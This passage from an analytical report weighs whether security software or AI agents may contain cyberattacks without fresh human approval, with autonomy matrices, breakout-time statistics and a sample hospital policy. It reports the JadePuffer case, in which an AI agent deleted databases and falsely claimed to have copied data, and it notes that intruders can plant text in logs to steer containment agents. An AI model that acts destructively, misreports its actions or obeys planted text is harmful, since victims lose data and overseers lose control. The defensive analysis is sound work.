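The NCSC's wording is the loosest, because the "human oversight" it recommends for higher-risk uses could mean a person who monitors the system and can intervene, rather than one who approves each action. It also suggests that organisations first run agents during office hours, when more people can watch them, and then on nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. That is prudent, but it delays automation longest in the hours when an approver is hardest to find.

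In a statement on the Hugging Face attack, which Aubley used to argue for speed, ASD (2026) repeated its advice that people approve high-impact or sensitive actions. It called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but wants organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature.

The British government is nevertheless preparing for more automation. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes Cyber Shield, a plan for national defence agents that would find vulnerabilities and threats at machine speed "before progressing towards automated remediation". Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, told SecurityBrief UK that human analysts alone can't match the pace of the threats, but questioned whether such agents would work as well in live critical infrastructure as in controlled tests,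 given the consequences of a mistake.

The Australian guidance gives two answers on whether a person must approve everyday containment, such as isolating an employee's laptop. Isolation changes the state of a system, so a person should approve it. But it is also narrow in scope and easy to reverse, so software may do it alone if somebody has approved it in advance. ASD's ACSC has software propose containment for human review in uncertain cases, which implies that clearer cases may need less review. Its *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends automated responses to incidents on internet-facing services, under the same three conditions. The most natural way to reconcile these passages is to count advance approval as the human decision for small, reversible actions and to require a fresh decision for larger ones.

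## The case for approving containment in advance

Advance approval lets people decide before an attack, rather than during one, which containment actions may run immediately, what evidence is required and which systems the actions may affect. Any action outside those conditions still needs fresh approval.

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a set of sample rules for SOCs, includes one for isolating a machine. The endpoint software must raise a high-confidence alert, such as one for confirmed ransomware, and more than ten of the security engines behind Google's threat-intelligence service must have flagged the file as malicious. The rule also has a condition about the addresses the machine has contacted, and it excludes machines on a list of critical servers. The draft joins two of the conditions with "AND/OR". An analyst could interpret that sensibly during an attack, but someone has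 to choose "AND" or "OR" before a program can follow the rule.

Customers can give advance approval to human analysts as well as to software. Expel, which monitors customers' systems, asks them to approve isolation beforehand so that its analysts can isolate a machine without calling first. Under Critical Insight's *Rapid Quarantine*, customers sort their machines and accounts into those to quarantine immediately, those to ask about, and those to leave connected while the company contacts the customer.

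### Hutchins's case for fixed rules

*Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 MalwareTech article by Marcus Hutchins, supports automatic containment but rejects most of the reasons vendors give for it. Hutchins is the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, a ransomware worm that infected computers around the world in 2017.

Hutchins points out that fast automated attacks are decades old. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. When vendors warn of "machine speed", they mean the few steps that ransomware crews still perform by hand, mainly gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. Hutchins thinks a simple script could automate those steps on most networks, and that criminals haven't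 done so because their attacks already succeed often enough.

Hutchins also doubts that many attackers use generative AI. He cites a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over an undefended simulated network in only three of ten attempts. This is the weakest part of his case, because the model's success was still rising with its budget, Anthropic has since released newer models, and the JadePuffer and Hugging Face attacks had already happened when he wrote. But he says his main argument holds even if AI is making attackers faster, because it concerns what happens after the alert.

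In many organisations, the SOC can't remove an intruder by itself. It declares an incident, other departments discuss what to do, and the process can take days. If the remedy takes 30 minutes and the average intruder breaks out in 29, a SOC that triages alerts in milliseconds will still act too late. Hutchins complains that most sellers of AI for SOCs ignore this delay.

His remedy first addresses credential theft. When someone logs in to a Windows machine remotely, a process called LSASS may keep a hash (a scrambled version) of their password in memory. An intruder who copies the hash can often use it in place of the password. If the IT department has used an administrator account to fix an employee's laptop, whoever controls that laptop may get the administrator's hash.

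Endpoint software is good at detecting this kind of copying, and Hutchins says that employees almost never set off the alert by accident. He therefore wants the software to respond by fixed rule, without AI or triage. It should disconnect the machine from both the internal network and the internet, and lock the exposed credentials. Otherwise, an intruder who has already moved to another machine could keep using a stolen password after staff have wiped the first one. For alerts like these, he recommends acting first and investigating afterwards, because staff can reconnect a machine but can't undo a ransomware attack.

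Even so, Hutchins would rather the theft failed. The Windows feature Credential Guard keeps the secrets in a protected area that the intruder can't read. Another, LAPS, stops an organisation's machines from sharing one local administrator password, which would let an intruder log in to all of them. Dividing the network into segments keeps employees' machines from connecting to each other when they don't need to. The SOC then has fewer intruders to stop in time, because it only has to deal with those who get past these defences.

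### Where Hutchins agrees with the vendors

Hutchins accepts that intruders move quickly, that losses rise steeply once they spread and that staff can easily reverse containment. He asks what any employee could do in a few minutes that would offset the cost of a ransomed network. His claim about accuracy is narrower than the vendors'. He trusts particular alerts, whereas Ontinue also wants software to decide unfamiliar cases at machine speed. He would leave generative AI out of the decision because he considers it slow and often inaccurate. An intruder also can't stop a fixed rule from acting by planting persuasive text in a log, an advantage Hutchins doesn't mention.

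He gives no measured error rate for credential-theft alerts, so his claim rests on his experience. Locking the credentials is also riskier than isolating the machine. He acknowledges that organisations often avoid it because it may disrupt the person or service that uses them. The exposed accounts could include a service account that processes payments, like the one in Tines's example.

The preventive measures reduce this risk. If administrators and important services never log in to employees' laptops, usually only the employee's own credentials need to be locked after a theft. An organisation that has followed the rest of Hutchins's advice can adopt his rule with little disruption. The choice is much harder for one with powerful accounts logged in everywhere.

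The rule also covers only some intrusions. The Devman 2.0 operators extracted passwords from memory, so the rule could have stopped them before they controlled the domain. The Lynx intruder arrived with an administrator's password and did not need to steal one to reach the domain controller.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Hutchins recommends rules but doesn't explain how an organisation should keep track of them. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table with a row for each security task in which an AI agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions, shown here with Zeltser's invented example for isolating machines.

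| Decision | What the organisation records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How independently the AI may take each kind of action | It reads data freely but isolates machines only with approval |
| Accountable person | Who answers for the AI's actions and renews its authority | The SOC manager, with an on-call incident response lead after hours |
| Gate | Where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action | An analyst approves each isolation; the response lead approves any server or more than five workstations |
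| Residual risk | What harm remains possible, and what limits it | The AI could isolate a machine the business needs; every isolation pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release the machine in minutes |
| Reevaluation | What reopens the decision, and when it expires | Two false isolations in a quarter keep or restore approval; a quarter of accurate ones can justify relaxing it |

Autonomy has five levels. At level 0 the AI plays no part, at level 1 it only advises, and at level 2 it acts after a person approves. At level 3 it acts alone within written limits and passes exceptions to a person. At level 4 it acts alone and a person audits the results. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser calls the move from level 2 to level 3 the biggest jump, because a person no longer approves each action. In the example, level 3 would let the agent isolate up to five workstations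 per incident when confidence in a detection is high.

Zeltser sets a separate level for each class of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An action counts as a write if the AI can undo every change it made, using the authority it already has. Isolating a machine qualifies, since the AI can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious program counts as a deletion because it destroys the contents of the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of the attack.

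When an agent reads material from outsiders, Zeltser advises either requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences or tightening the limits on them. This applies to most containment agents, because intruders can plant text in the logs these agents read. If the limit is five workstations per incident, planted text could cause an agent to disconnect five at most.

### Limits on what software may do alone

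Sorting actions by reversibility can be hard. UnderDefense wants a person to approve every isolation but lets software add a firewall rule by itself as long as it notifies staff, even though a bad rule could cut off every customer. Zeltser therefore also considers the "blast radius", meaning how much damage a wrong action could do, and asks whether staff can undo the action faster than the damage spreads.

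Two research designs add a test before containment. The system in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) tries each action on a digital copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only working server that translates names into network addresses. It also writes a script to reverse each action, and can take only reversible ones by itself. *AgentSOC* (2026) sends high-impact plans to analysts and starts the rest with a dry run. These tests can reveal only the dependencies that somebody has included in the model, so they would miss an undocumented link between an account and the payment system.

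Lists of protected systems are simpler and older. Rapid7 (2020) already let customers exclude critical servers, users and devices from containment before generative AI reached the market. Rapid7's *Eligibility Requirements* limit the lists to 1,000 machines and 1,000 users, which makes it harder to exempt a whole company. The lists need maintenance, because the software will treat a new payment server like any other machine until somebody adds it to the list.

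Caps on the number of machines are also an ordinary product setting. Palo Alto Networks' *Automation settings* let an administrator limit how many machines the software may isolate in a given number of hours, though there is no cap if the setting is off. C1, whose software automates changes to accounts and access, pauses an automation that exceeds its limit and queues further events for review. During mass encryption, the machines waiting in such a queue would actually be under attack.

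### Partial and temporary containment

Software can also restrict a machine without isolating it, or isolate it only briefly. Finn (2025), in *Auto-Color Backdoor*, describes an attack on a chemicals company in which the intruder exploited a flaw in an internet-facing server. Software from Darktrace, Finn's employer, restricted the server to its usual behaviour and connections for 30 minutes so that normal work could continue.

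The intruder also continued. About ten hours later they made the server download a script, and a day after the first exploit they installed Auto-Color, a program for controlling the machine remotely. An alert about that program led Darktrace's analysts to investigate and extend the restrictions by 24 hours. The program never reached its operators' server. The first restriction had gained half an hour, but the decisive extension came only the next day. Because each copy of Auto-Color is a unique file, a rule that requires ten security engines to recognise the file might never have taken effect.

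Time limits on automatic isolation are now common. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Microsoft's automatic isolation of workstations lifts after a set period unless staff release the machine sooner. Vectra AI's *Spot, Stop, and Lock It with Vectra* describes isolation that lasts one to 24 hours and starts once a machine's threat and certainty scores pass thresholds the customer sets. A limit keeps a mistaken isolation from lasting for days if staff forget it, but it also lets an intruder back onto the network if nobody has investigated. The limit should therefore be long enough for someone to respond, and the software should page that person when isolation begins.

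### Veto windows and office hours

With a veto window, the software announces an action and carries it out after a short wait unless somebody objects. Rapid7 offers something similar for containment by its analysts, and customers can cancel the action or speed it up from their phones before it runs. The main difference from ordinary approval is that containment goes ahead if nobody answers, instead of waiting while the intruder stays connected.

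Darktrace describes a customer whose software had to wait for human confirmation before acting. A proposed action went unanswered, probably because it came early in the morning before staff were online. Darktrace detected hundreds of thousands of connections to the attackers' control servers before the customer removed the infected machine. The company argues that automatic mode would have prevented the attack entirely by blocking the machine's outgoing connections for an hour. The Auto-Color case gives reason to doubt this, because that intruder outlasted a temporary restriction. A five-minute veto window would have achieved almost as much as automatic mode while leaving time to object.

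The delay still holds up containment by five minutes in every real attack unless someone cuts it short, and that is too long once encryption has begun. An organisation can instead set different rules for different times. In a sample policy from Deepwatch, another provider of monitoring and response, analysts approve the isolation of employees' workstations during business hours, and software isolates them automatically at night and on weekends.

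### How software earns more authority

Advance approval can begin with a trial in which people still approve every action. UnderDefense would give an agent more authority only if its measured false-positive performance justifies it and a human administrator agrees. *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), a conference talk, likewise describes autonomy as something customers grant over time, based on evidence, rather than a feature vendors supply.

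The amount of evidence matters more than the length of the trial. If an agent proposes ten isolations in a quarter and all ten are correct, that is only weak evidence of a low error rate, because an agent that is wrong 25% of the time would still get ten out of ten in about one quarter in eighteen (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). It takes about 300 correct isolations in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Few organisations isolate that many machines in a quarter, so most would have to pool results across customers, wait longer or accept a higher possible error rate on machines where mistakes do little harm.

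Zeltser's signal for withdrawing authority has a similar weakness. Two false isolations are alarming out of 20 isolations but reassuring out of 2,000, so a large organisation should track the rate as well as the count.

Agreement with analysts is also only as informative as their judgement. If they approve every request without looking, they will always agree with the agent. A better trial would have them judge a sample of alerts before seeing the agent's recommendation, and check the results against what later investigation found.

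### A policy for four systems

The following policy is for an imaginary hospital, and its numbers are illustrative. Each row would also need an accountable person and an expiry date.

| System | What runs without fresh approval | Evidence required | What needs a fresh decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | Isolate it and lock the employee's account, for up to five laptops per incident | High-confidence alert for credential theft or ransomware | Any further laptops: incident response lead |
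| Executive's account | End its sessions at once; lock it for an hour after a five-minute veto window | Unfamiliar login followed by a suspicious new inbox rule | A longer lock: SOC manager |
| Domain controller | Block the traffic the attack is using; disable new administrator accounts that have no change record | Matching signals from two security products | Full isolation: incident response lead and the directory's administrator |
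| Server for medication orders | Restrict it to its usual connections for an hour | Contact with a known attack server | Disconnection: senior clinician on call |

The laptop row combines Hutchins's trigger with Zeltser's limit, and is the easiest to justify because mistakes are cheap.

Executives' accounts are hard to contain partly because of office politics. Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the identity security company Permiso, says in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* that people who take down the chief executive's e-mail worry about getting fired. Deepwatch's sample policy limits the response on executives' accounts to monitoring at all hours. Vectra AI, by contrast, lets customers make an account's importance one of the triggers for locking it. An intruder can do a great deal with an executive's e-mail, so leaving it open is hard to defend on security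 grounds. If the sessions are ended, the executive only has to log in again, and the veto window gives an assistant or analyst time to explain an unexpected trip abroad.

The domain controller row uses Microsoft's kind of partial containment. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) explains that Microsoft also uses it on other servers that the whole network depends on. The row also covers what the intruder has created. In the Lynx case, the three accounts with imitation names could have been disabled under this row without affecting any real employee. But the stolen administrator account and the remote-access program would have stayed in place until somebody investigated.

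The decision in the last row depends on patient safety. MITRE warns in its playbook for medical devices that disruptions to clinical care can put patients at risk. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, wants clinical leaders to approve any action that takes a life-critical device offline, and the same reasoning applies to a server that nurses use to check which drugs to give. Clinicians could still agree in advance to disconnect the server and switch to paper once ransomware starts encrypting it, since the wards will probably lose it anyway.

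### Permissions that nobody revisits

A permission that was sensible in January may be dangerous by December if the company has since moved its order system to a machine that the policy treats as an ordinary workstation. If nobody reviews the policy, advance approval becomes a blanket permission. People may also grant too much at the start. Darktrace says many customers switch from confirming each action to full autonomy within weeks, which may be too little time to see a rare mistake. Many organisations have no policy to review. In a 2026 SANS survey that Zeltser cites, 39% said their use of generative AI for security was informal, with no policy behind it.

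Zeltser's main answer is to make every permission expire. On the expiry date, any authority above level 2 drops to level 2, and a person must approve each action until the accountable person renews the permission based on the AI's recent record. Zeltser intends this to be inconvenient. A significant change to the underlying model also reopens the decision, because the agent's authority was based on its record with the old model.

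Zeltser underplays a drawback of letting permissions expire. If a permission lapses on a Friday evening, the software will wait all weekend for approvals that nobody is there to give. Organisations could avoid this by having permissions expire on weekday mornings and warning the accountable person well beforehand.

Renewal can also become a formality, so Zeltser recommends counting overdue renewals and those with no recorded evidence. He would also compare a sample of rows with the tools' settings. This check matters because, as he notes, few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. An organisation may have decided to let software isolate five workstations but be running a tool that will isolate all of them.

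## What breakout times measure

Any rule about who approves containment depends on how quickly intruders move. The case for containing an attack before a human approves rests on the assumptions that an intruder's next damaging move often comes within minutes and that losses rise sharply once the intruder has spread. Most of the evidence on both points comes from security companies, which differ in when they start and stop timing an intrusion.

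CrowdStrike (2026) publishes breakout times, as does *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), which summarizes the annual threat report from ReliaQuest, a seller of automated security operations. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, instead measures how soon intruders reach exfiltration. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Google's Mandiant measures how soon one criminal group passes its access to another. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives the time to the first attempt on Active Directory, the Windows account directory that domain controllers hold.

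| Company | Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Statistic | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 29 minutes; fastest 27 seconds | First access | Move to another system | Average | Criminal intrusions it observed in 2025 |
| ReliaQuest | 34 minutes; fastest 4 minutes | First access | Lateral movement | Average | Customers' incidents in 2025 |
| Unit 42 | 72 minutes | First access | Exfiltration | Fastest quarter | Over 750 major incidents, October 2024 to September 2025 |
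| Mandiant | 22 seconds | First access | Hand-off to a second group | Median | The 9% of its 2025 investigations that involved a hand-off |
| Mandiant | 14 days | Intruder's arrival | Detection | Median | Its 2025 investigations |
| Sophos | 3.4 hours | First access | Attempt on Active Directory | Median | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Sophos | 3 days | Intruder's arrival | Detection | Median | The same 661 cases |

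A single intrusion could produce several of these numbers. A criminal group might infect a laptop and pass access to a partner within 22 seconds. The partner might reach a second machine after 29 minutes, try the directory server after 3.4 hours and go unnoticed until the third day. If "attacker speed" covers all of these measurements, it could mean seconds, minutes, hours or days for the same attack.

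Dwell time depends on the defenders as well as the intruder, because it ends when somebody notices the intrusion. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who take IT jobs under false identities, both of which had a median dwell time of 122 days. The rise therefore doesn't show that criminals slowed down.

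Palo Alto Networks has described its 72-minute figure loosely. Its blog post *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) attributes the figure to "the fastest cases we investigated", which sounds like the single fastest time. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), a version of the company's press release, states more precisely that the fastest 25% of intrusions reached exfiltration in 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes the year before. Expert Insights' *90% of Breaches Linked to Preventable Gaps, Unit 42 Finds* (2026) reproduces a chart from the report with a caption that also refers to "first-quartile attacks". At least three-quarters of the intrusions therefore took longer than 72 minutes.

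An average breakout time doesn't show how many intruders are fast. Nine intruders who take 10 minutes each and one who takes 200 have an average breakout time of 29 minutes, and so do ten intruders who take 29 minutes each. A SOC that always contained an attack 20 minutes after first access would stop one intruder in the first group and all ten in the second. CrowdStrike (2022) once published a more useful figure alongside its average. The average for criminal intrusions was 84 minutes, and 30% of those intruders broke out in under 30 minutes.

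Record times are even less informative. The fastest of 10,000 intrusions will usually be quicker than the fastest of 100, so a company that watches more customers each year can expect new records even if attackers don't change.

It can also be hard to decide when breakout time starts. Sophos points out that criminals may have stolen a password long before anyone used it. The breakout time might be months if first access means the theft, or ten minutes, as in the Lynx case, if it means the first login to the victim's network. The login is the more useful starting point for containment, since the victim's own software can rarely detect a password being traded on a criminal forum.

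### The 22-second hand-off

Ontinue's argument for removing the approval step relied on a median breakout time of 22 seconds from unnamed reports. The number matches Mandiant's median hand-off time and probably comes from it. If so, Ontinue misread it, because a hand-off doesn't require anyone to reach a second machine.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks, often through malicious advertisements or by tricking employees into running a command. In 2022, such groups took a median of more than eight hours to pass their access to a partner. Now the first group often installs the partner's malware, or a hidden connection for the partner to use, during the original infection. The 22-second figure may be little more than the time it takes one malicious program to download another onto the same computer.

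The partner may not start work immediately. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. That group later destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware. Isolating the first infected computer within an hour might have kept the group out.

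Hand-offs are also a minority of cases, although their share of Mandiant's investigations rose from 4% in 2022 to 9% in 2025. A SOC might treat a routine malware alert on one laptop as minor and leave it until the afternoon, by which time a ransomware group may already control the laptop. Kutscher sensibly wants staff to treat such alerts as warnings of a second intrusion and deal with them before the second group begins.

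### Intruders who never get to move

An intruder has no breakout time if defenders stop them on the first machine. An average that leaves out these intruders makes attackers look faster than they are.

Suppose four intruders would reach a second machine after 10, 20, 60 and 120 minutes if nobody interfered. Their true average is 52.5 minutes. If defenders stop everyone who is still on the first machine at 45 minutes, only the first two intruders break out, and the observed average is 15 minutes.

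The average also depends on how fast the defenders are. If they had needed 90 minutes, the third intruder would also have got through, and the observed average would have been 30 minutes. By cutting their time from 90 minutes to 45, the defenders would halve the published breakout time, and attackers would appear to have become twice as fast.

CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* explains that the company calculated its averages from intrusions "where we detected lateral movement" and where it could identify the group responsible. The company's two announcements of its 2026 report don't specify how it now treats intruders who never moved laterally. If the method is the same, better defence could account for part of the fall in the average. Sophos believes that many defenders have become much quicker at detecting attacks in the last couple of years.

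The standard statistical remedy is to keep the stopped intruders in the data and record that each had not moved by 45 minutes. In the example, two of the four intruders moved within 20 minutes and the other two took longer than 45. Defenders still don't know the true average, but they can tell that containment at 15 minutes would have stopped three of the four, which is more useful.

Even with the correction, two of the four intruders moved within 20 minutes, and a defender who needs half an hour would be too late to stop either from spreading. The correction therefore doesn't refute the premise that attackers often spread within minutes, but an organisation can't work out from a published average what share of its own intruders would spread before it could respond.

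Security companies also see different kinds of victim. Sophos drew 84% of its cases from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Its median dwell time was two days among customers it already monitored and five days among those who called its incident responders. No sample includes intruders who were never detected, many of whom are probably slow and careful.

### CrowdStrike's averages since 2017

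CrowdStrike has published breakout times for longer than the other companies, so its series is the main evidence that attackers are speeding up.

| CrowdStrike report | Average breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2018, on attacks in 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| 2019, on attacks in 2018 | 9 hours 42 minutes for criminal groups |
| September 2021 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| 2022 annual report | 1 hour 38 minutes for criminal groups |
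| September 2022 | 1 hour 24 minutes for criminal groups |
| 2024, on attacks in 2023 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 2025, on attacks in 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2026, on attacks in 2025 | 29 minutes for criminal groups |

The first two rows are not comparable because CrowdStrike's report on 2017 averaged the incidents it had observed, while its report a year later separated criminals from state-backed groups. Even so, breakout times rose at first, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike report says breakout time for threat actors is increasing* reported. The fastest groups in 2018 worked for the Russian state. CrowdStrike (2019) put their average at 18 minutes 49 seconds, well below the criminal average in 2025.

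CrowdStrike's *Adversaries are Accelerating Targeted Access to Critical Networks* (2021) describes the 92-minute average as a threefold decrease from 2020, which implies a 2020 average of about four and a half hours. Such a large change in one year probably reflects changes in which intrusions the company saw as well as in how attackers behaved.

CrowdStrike may also have widened its definition. It originally timed movement to other machines within the network, but now refers to "another system" and describes intruders who move between laptops, online accounts and cloud services. Opening a second cloud application with a stolen login may take seconds. If CrowdStrike counts that as a breakout, the average breakout time would fall as more attacks moved to the cloud.

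The fastest breakout times have fallen along with the averages. CrowdStrike (2024) gave the fastest breakout of 2023 as 2 minutes 7 seconds, and eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike 2025 Global Threat Report* gives 51 seconds for 2024. The record is now 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the latest change in the average as a 65% increase in speed, which is equivalent to a 40% decrease in time.

### Whether AI explains the fall

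CrowdStrike attributes much of the increase in attackers' speed to AI. Adam Meyers, who runs its work against attackers, says that AI is "compressing the time between intent and execution". The company also counted 89% more attacks by groups that use AI, which is evidence that those groups attack more often but doesn't show that they move faster.

Much of the fall in breakout times came too early for generative AI to explain. The average for criminal attackers had dropped from 9 hours 42 minutes to 1 hour 24 minutes by September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has since fallen by another two-thirds, and AI may have contributed to this later decline.

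Stolen privileges are a rival explanation. In 47% of ReliaQuest's incidents, the intruder had high privileges from the start and didn't have to spend time acquiring them. Feminella and Keyes say that this drives the speed. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026) likewise attributes defenders' difficulties to attackers who manipulate employees, through social engineering, to reach powerful accounts sooner. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026), ReliaQuest has also credited automation and AI, on the grounds that 80% of ransomware groups used one or both. That figure could include groups whose only automation is an ordinary script.

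Mandiant and Sophos are more sceptical about AI's role in attacks. Kutscher writes that attackers are using AI to work faster, but that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures. Sophos verified only one attacker's use of generative AI in its cases for the year, a fake video that the recipient reported before it did any harm.

Sophos concedes that AI use is hard to prove, since an e-mail written by a model can look the same as one written carefully by a person. Its low count is therefore weak evidence that attackers weren't using AI. But Sophos also found that attackers went after Active Directory 70% faster than the year before, and it says they mostly used the same tools and techniques as before. This suggests that intruders can speed up considerably without new technology.

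*The Machine-Speed Mandate* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that exfiltration took 25 minutes in some of Unit 42's simulated AI-assisted attacks. The simulations are evidence of what AI could do, but they can't show that real intruders in 2025 were using it this way. A better test would compare intruders who use AI with intruders who don't, matched by the privileges they start with. CrowdStrike's announcements compare one year with another, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of stolen passwords, a shift to the cloud or faster defenders.

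Stronger login security could slow intruders down again if their speed comes mostly from stolen administrator accounts. If it comes mostly from AI, breakout times will probably keep falling as models improve, even with better login security.

### What JadePuffer did, and how fast

All those assessments concern 2025. The JadePuffer attack, which a language model carried out, became public in July 2026. Sysdig's account, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), gives exact times for parts of the attack.

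The agent got in through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, by exploiting a known flaw that let anybody run code on the server. It searched the server for passwords and keys, explored the internal network and set up a task that contacted the attacker every 30 minutes. It then attacked a second server, which held the victim's production database and was also exposed to the internet. The agent logged in to the database with the most powerful account, but Sysdig doesn't know where the agent got the password.

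The 31 seconds that Badlani and Bansal cite came after this move, when the agent corrected a failed login. The agent had created an administrator account in a service that stores settings for the victim's other programs. At 19:34:36 UTC it tried to log in with the new account and failed. It tested two possible explanations and sent a correction at 19:35:07, and the login worked 11 seconds later. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the 15-line correction.

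Clark doesn't give the time between the first access and the attack on the second server, so JadePuffer has no published breakout time. He also mentions planted text and a "jail" on the Langflow server, which suggests the server was a decoy for recording attackers. If so, the first half of the operation shows how the agent behaves when nobody is trying to stop it.

On the database server, the agent spent about eight minutes looking for a way to break out of the database into the machine running it. It then encrypted all 1,342 stored settings, deleted the originals and began deleting whole databases. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the settings even by paying. The agent claimed in its comments that it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

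Other observers are less impressed. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* notes that the operation still needed human involvement. ZeroFox (2026), which monitors criminal forums, considers the code such agents write unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work. It had not yet seen ready-made kits for these attacks on sale. The lost key shows that unreliable agents are no safer for victims, even if they may earn criminals less money.

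The eight minutes of probing are more relevant to containment than the 31 seconds. A defender who noticed the strange database activity and cut the server off during the probing would have saved all the settings. Isolating the Langflow server would have closed the route the agent was using, but the database would still have been exposed to the internet, and the attacker would still have had its most powerful password.

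### How quickly ransomware encrypts files

Losses rise fastest once encryption starts. In 2022, the data-analysis company Splunk timed how long ransomware took to encrypt 98,561 files totalling 53 gigabytes. Davis's *Gone in 52 Seconds…and 42 Minutes* describes the 400 runs, which covered ten samples from each of ten ransomware families on four Windows set-ups.

LockBit, the fastest family, had a median encryption time of 5 minutes 50 seconds, or about 280 files a second. At that rate, it would encrypt about 2,800 more files during each ten-second delay. The slowest family, Mespinoza, took almost two hours, and one sample of another family took more than three and a half hours.

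Splunk's headline figure is 42 minutes 52 seconds, which it labels the average of the ten medians, although the medians it published average about 44 minutes. SC Media notes that the figure drops below half an hour without the two slowest families. Neither figure is safe for planning, because a victim may face a faster family, and four of the ten finished in under 15 minutes.

These times are for one machine. An intruder who controls the domain can start the ransomware on hundreds of machines at once, and encrypting the whole network then takes little longer than encrypting its slowest computer. Isolating a machine can keep the ransomware from reaching shared folders and other computers, but it can't stop a program already running on that machine. A person or a piece of software has to kill the program to save the remaining local files.

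Newer attacks make file counts less useful. Kutscher reports that criminals now target the systems that host virtual machines. They can disable every virtual machine on a system's storage at once by encrypting that storage. A single database command encrypted JadePuffer's 1,342 settings. In such cases, almost no time may pass between the first loss and the last.

Davis hypothesized that a victim can't respond effectively once ransomware is running, and his results led him to recommend detecting intruders earlier. His hypothesis is probably right for human responders, but software can sometimes do better, as Defender did when it stopped encryption at the shipping company after 68 seconds.

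Encryption has also fallen from more than 90% of Unit 42's extortion cases in earlier years to 78% in 2025. Some criminals now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, so their victims' loss occurs when the data is stolen.

### What containment still saves after breakout

Reaching a second machine does little damage by itself. The large losses come later, when the intruder takes over the directory, copies the data, destroys the backups or encrypts the files. How much late containment can save depends on which of these the intruder has already done.

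Intruders often leave plenty of time between these steps. In Sophos' cases, exfiltration came about 79 hours after the attack began, more than three days after the typical first attempt on Active Directory. An organisation that had noticed such an intruder on the first day could still have prevented the theft by containing the attack several hours after breakout.

Sophos puts exfiltration 1.87 hours before detection, so in a typical case the data had gone before anyone could propose containment. Removing the approval step would not have prevented the theft. Containment could still prevent encryption, and Sophos describes ransomware groups that had stolen data before defenders stopped them from encrypting it.

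A minority of intrusions move faster and leave defenders much less time. CrowdStrike recorded one in which exfiltration began within four minutes of access, and the fastest case ReliaQuest recorded took six minutes. Copying a large archive takes time, so cutting the connection partway through still protects whatever the intruder hasn't yet sent.

The final steps also tend to come outside business hours. According to Sophos, attackers launched 88% of ransomware and carried out 79% of exfiltration outside those hours. Random timing would produce a share of 70%, since business hours from eight to six on weekdays cover only 30% of the week. Stronger evidence comes from 321 cases in which Sophos could establish when the attack started. Of these, 37% started between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than twice the share expected by chance.

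Delay can let an attack spread even when containment eventually works. In one of Sophos' cases, an attacker sent employees phishing e-mails, stole the passwords of those who responded and used their accounts to send a second wave to their colleagues. The company was slow to reset the stolen passwords, so the attacker kept a session open and sent a third wave nearly a week later. The attack affected more than a fifth of the company's employees before Sophos' responders stopped it, though it did the company little harm.

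Containment also becomes harder as the intruder spreads. Before breakout, isolating one machine and locking one account may be enough. Afterwards, staff have to find every machine, account and hidden connection the intruder has acquired, and any they miss leaves the intruder a way back in. In some of Mandiant's cases, intruders forced password changes on privileged accounts and locked the defenders out of emergency access. The defenders could then no longer carry out some containment actions, however quickly somebody approved them.

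## How long approval takes and what the approver adds

Removing approval saves much time only if approval causes much of the delay in containment. Organisations that respond by hand often need hours to contain an attack, but those hours also include noticing the alert, investigating it and working out what to do. Published figures rarely list the wait for approval separately, so most organisations that want to know how long it takes will have to measure it themselves.

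### How to measure approval latency

Software that sends approval requests can log the time of every step. The table shows the steps of an invented request to isolate a laptop early on a Sunday morning.

| Logged event | Time | Since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The software proposes isolation | 02:10:00 | |
| The on-call analyst's phone receives the request | 02:10:05 | 5 seconds |
| The analyst opens it | 02:31:05 | 21 minutes |
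| The analyst approves it | 02:32:00 | 55 seconds |
| The command goes out | 02:32:02 | 2 seconds |

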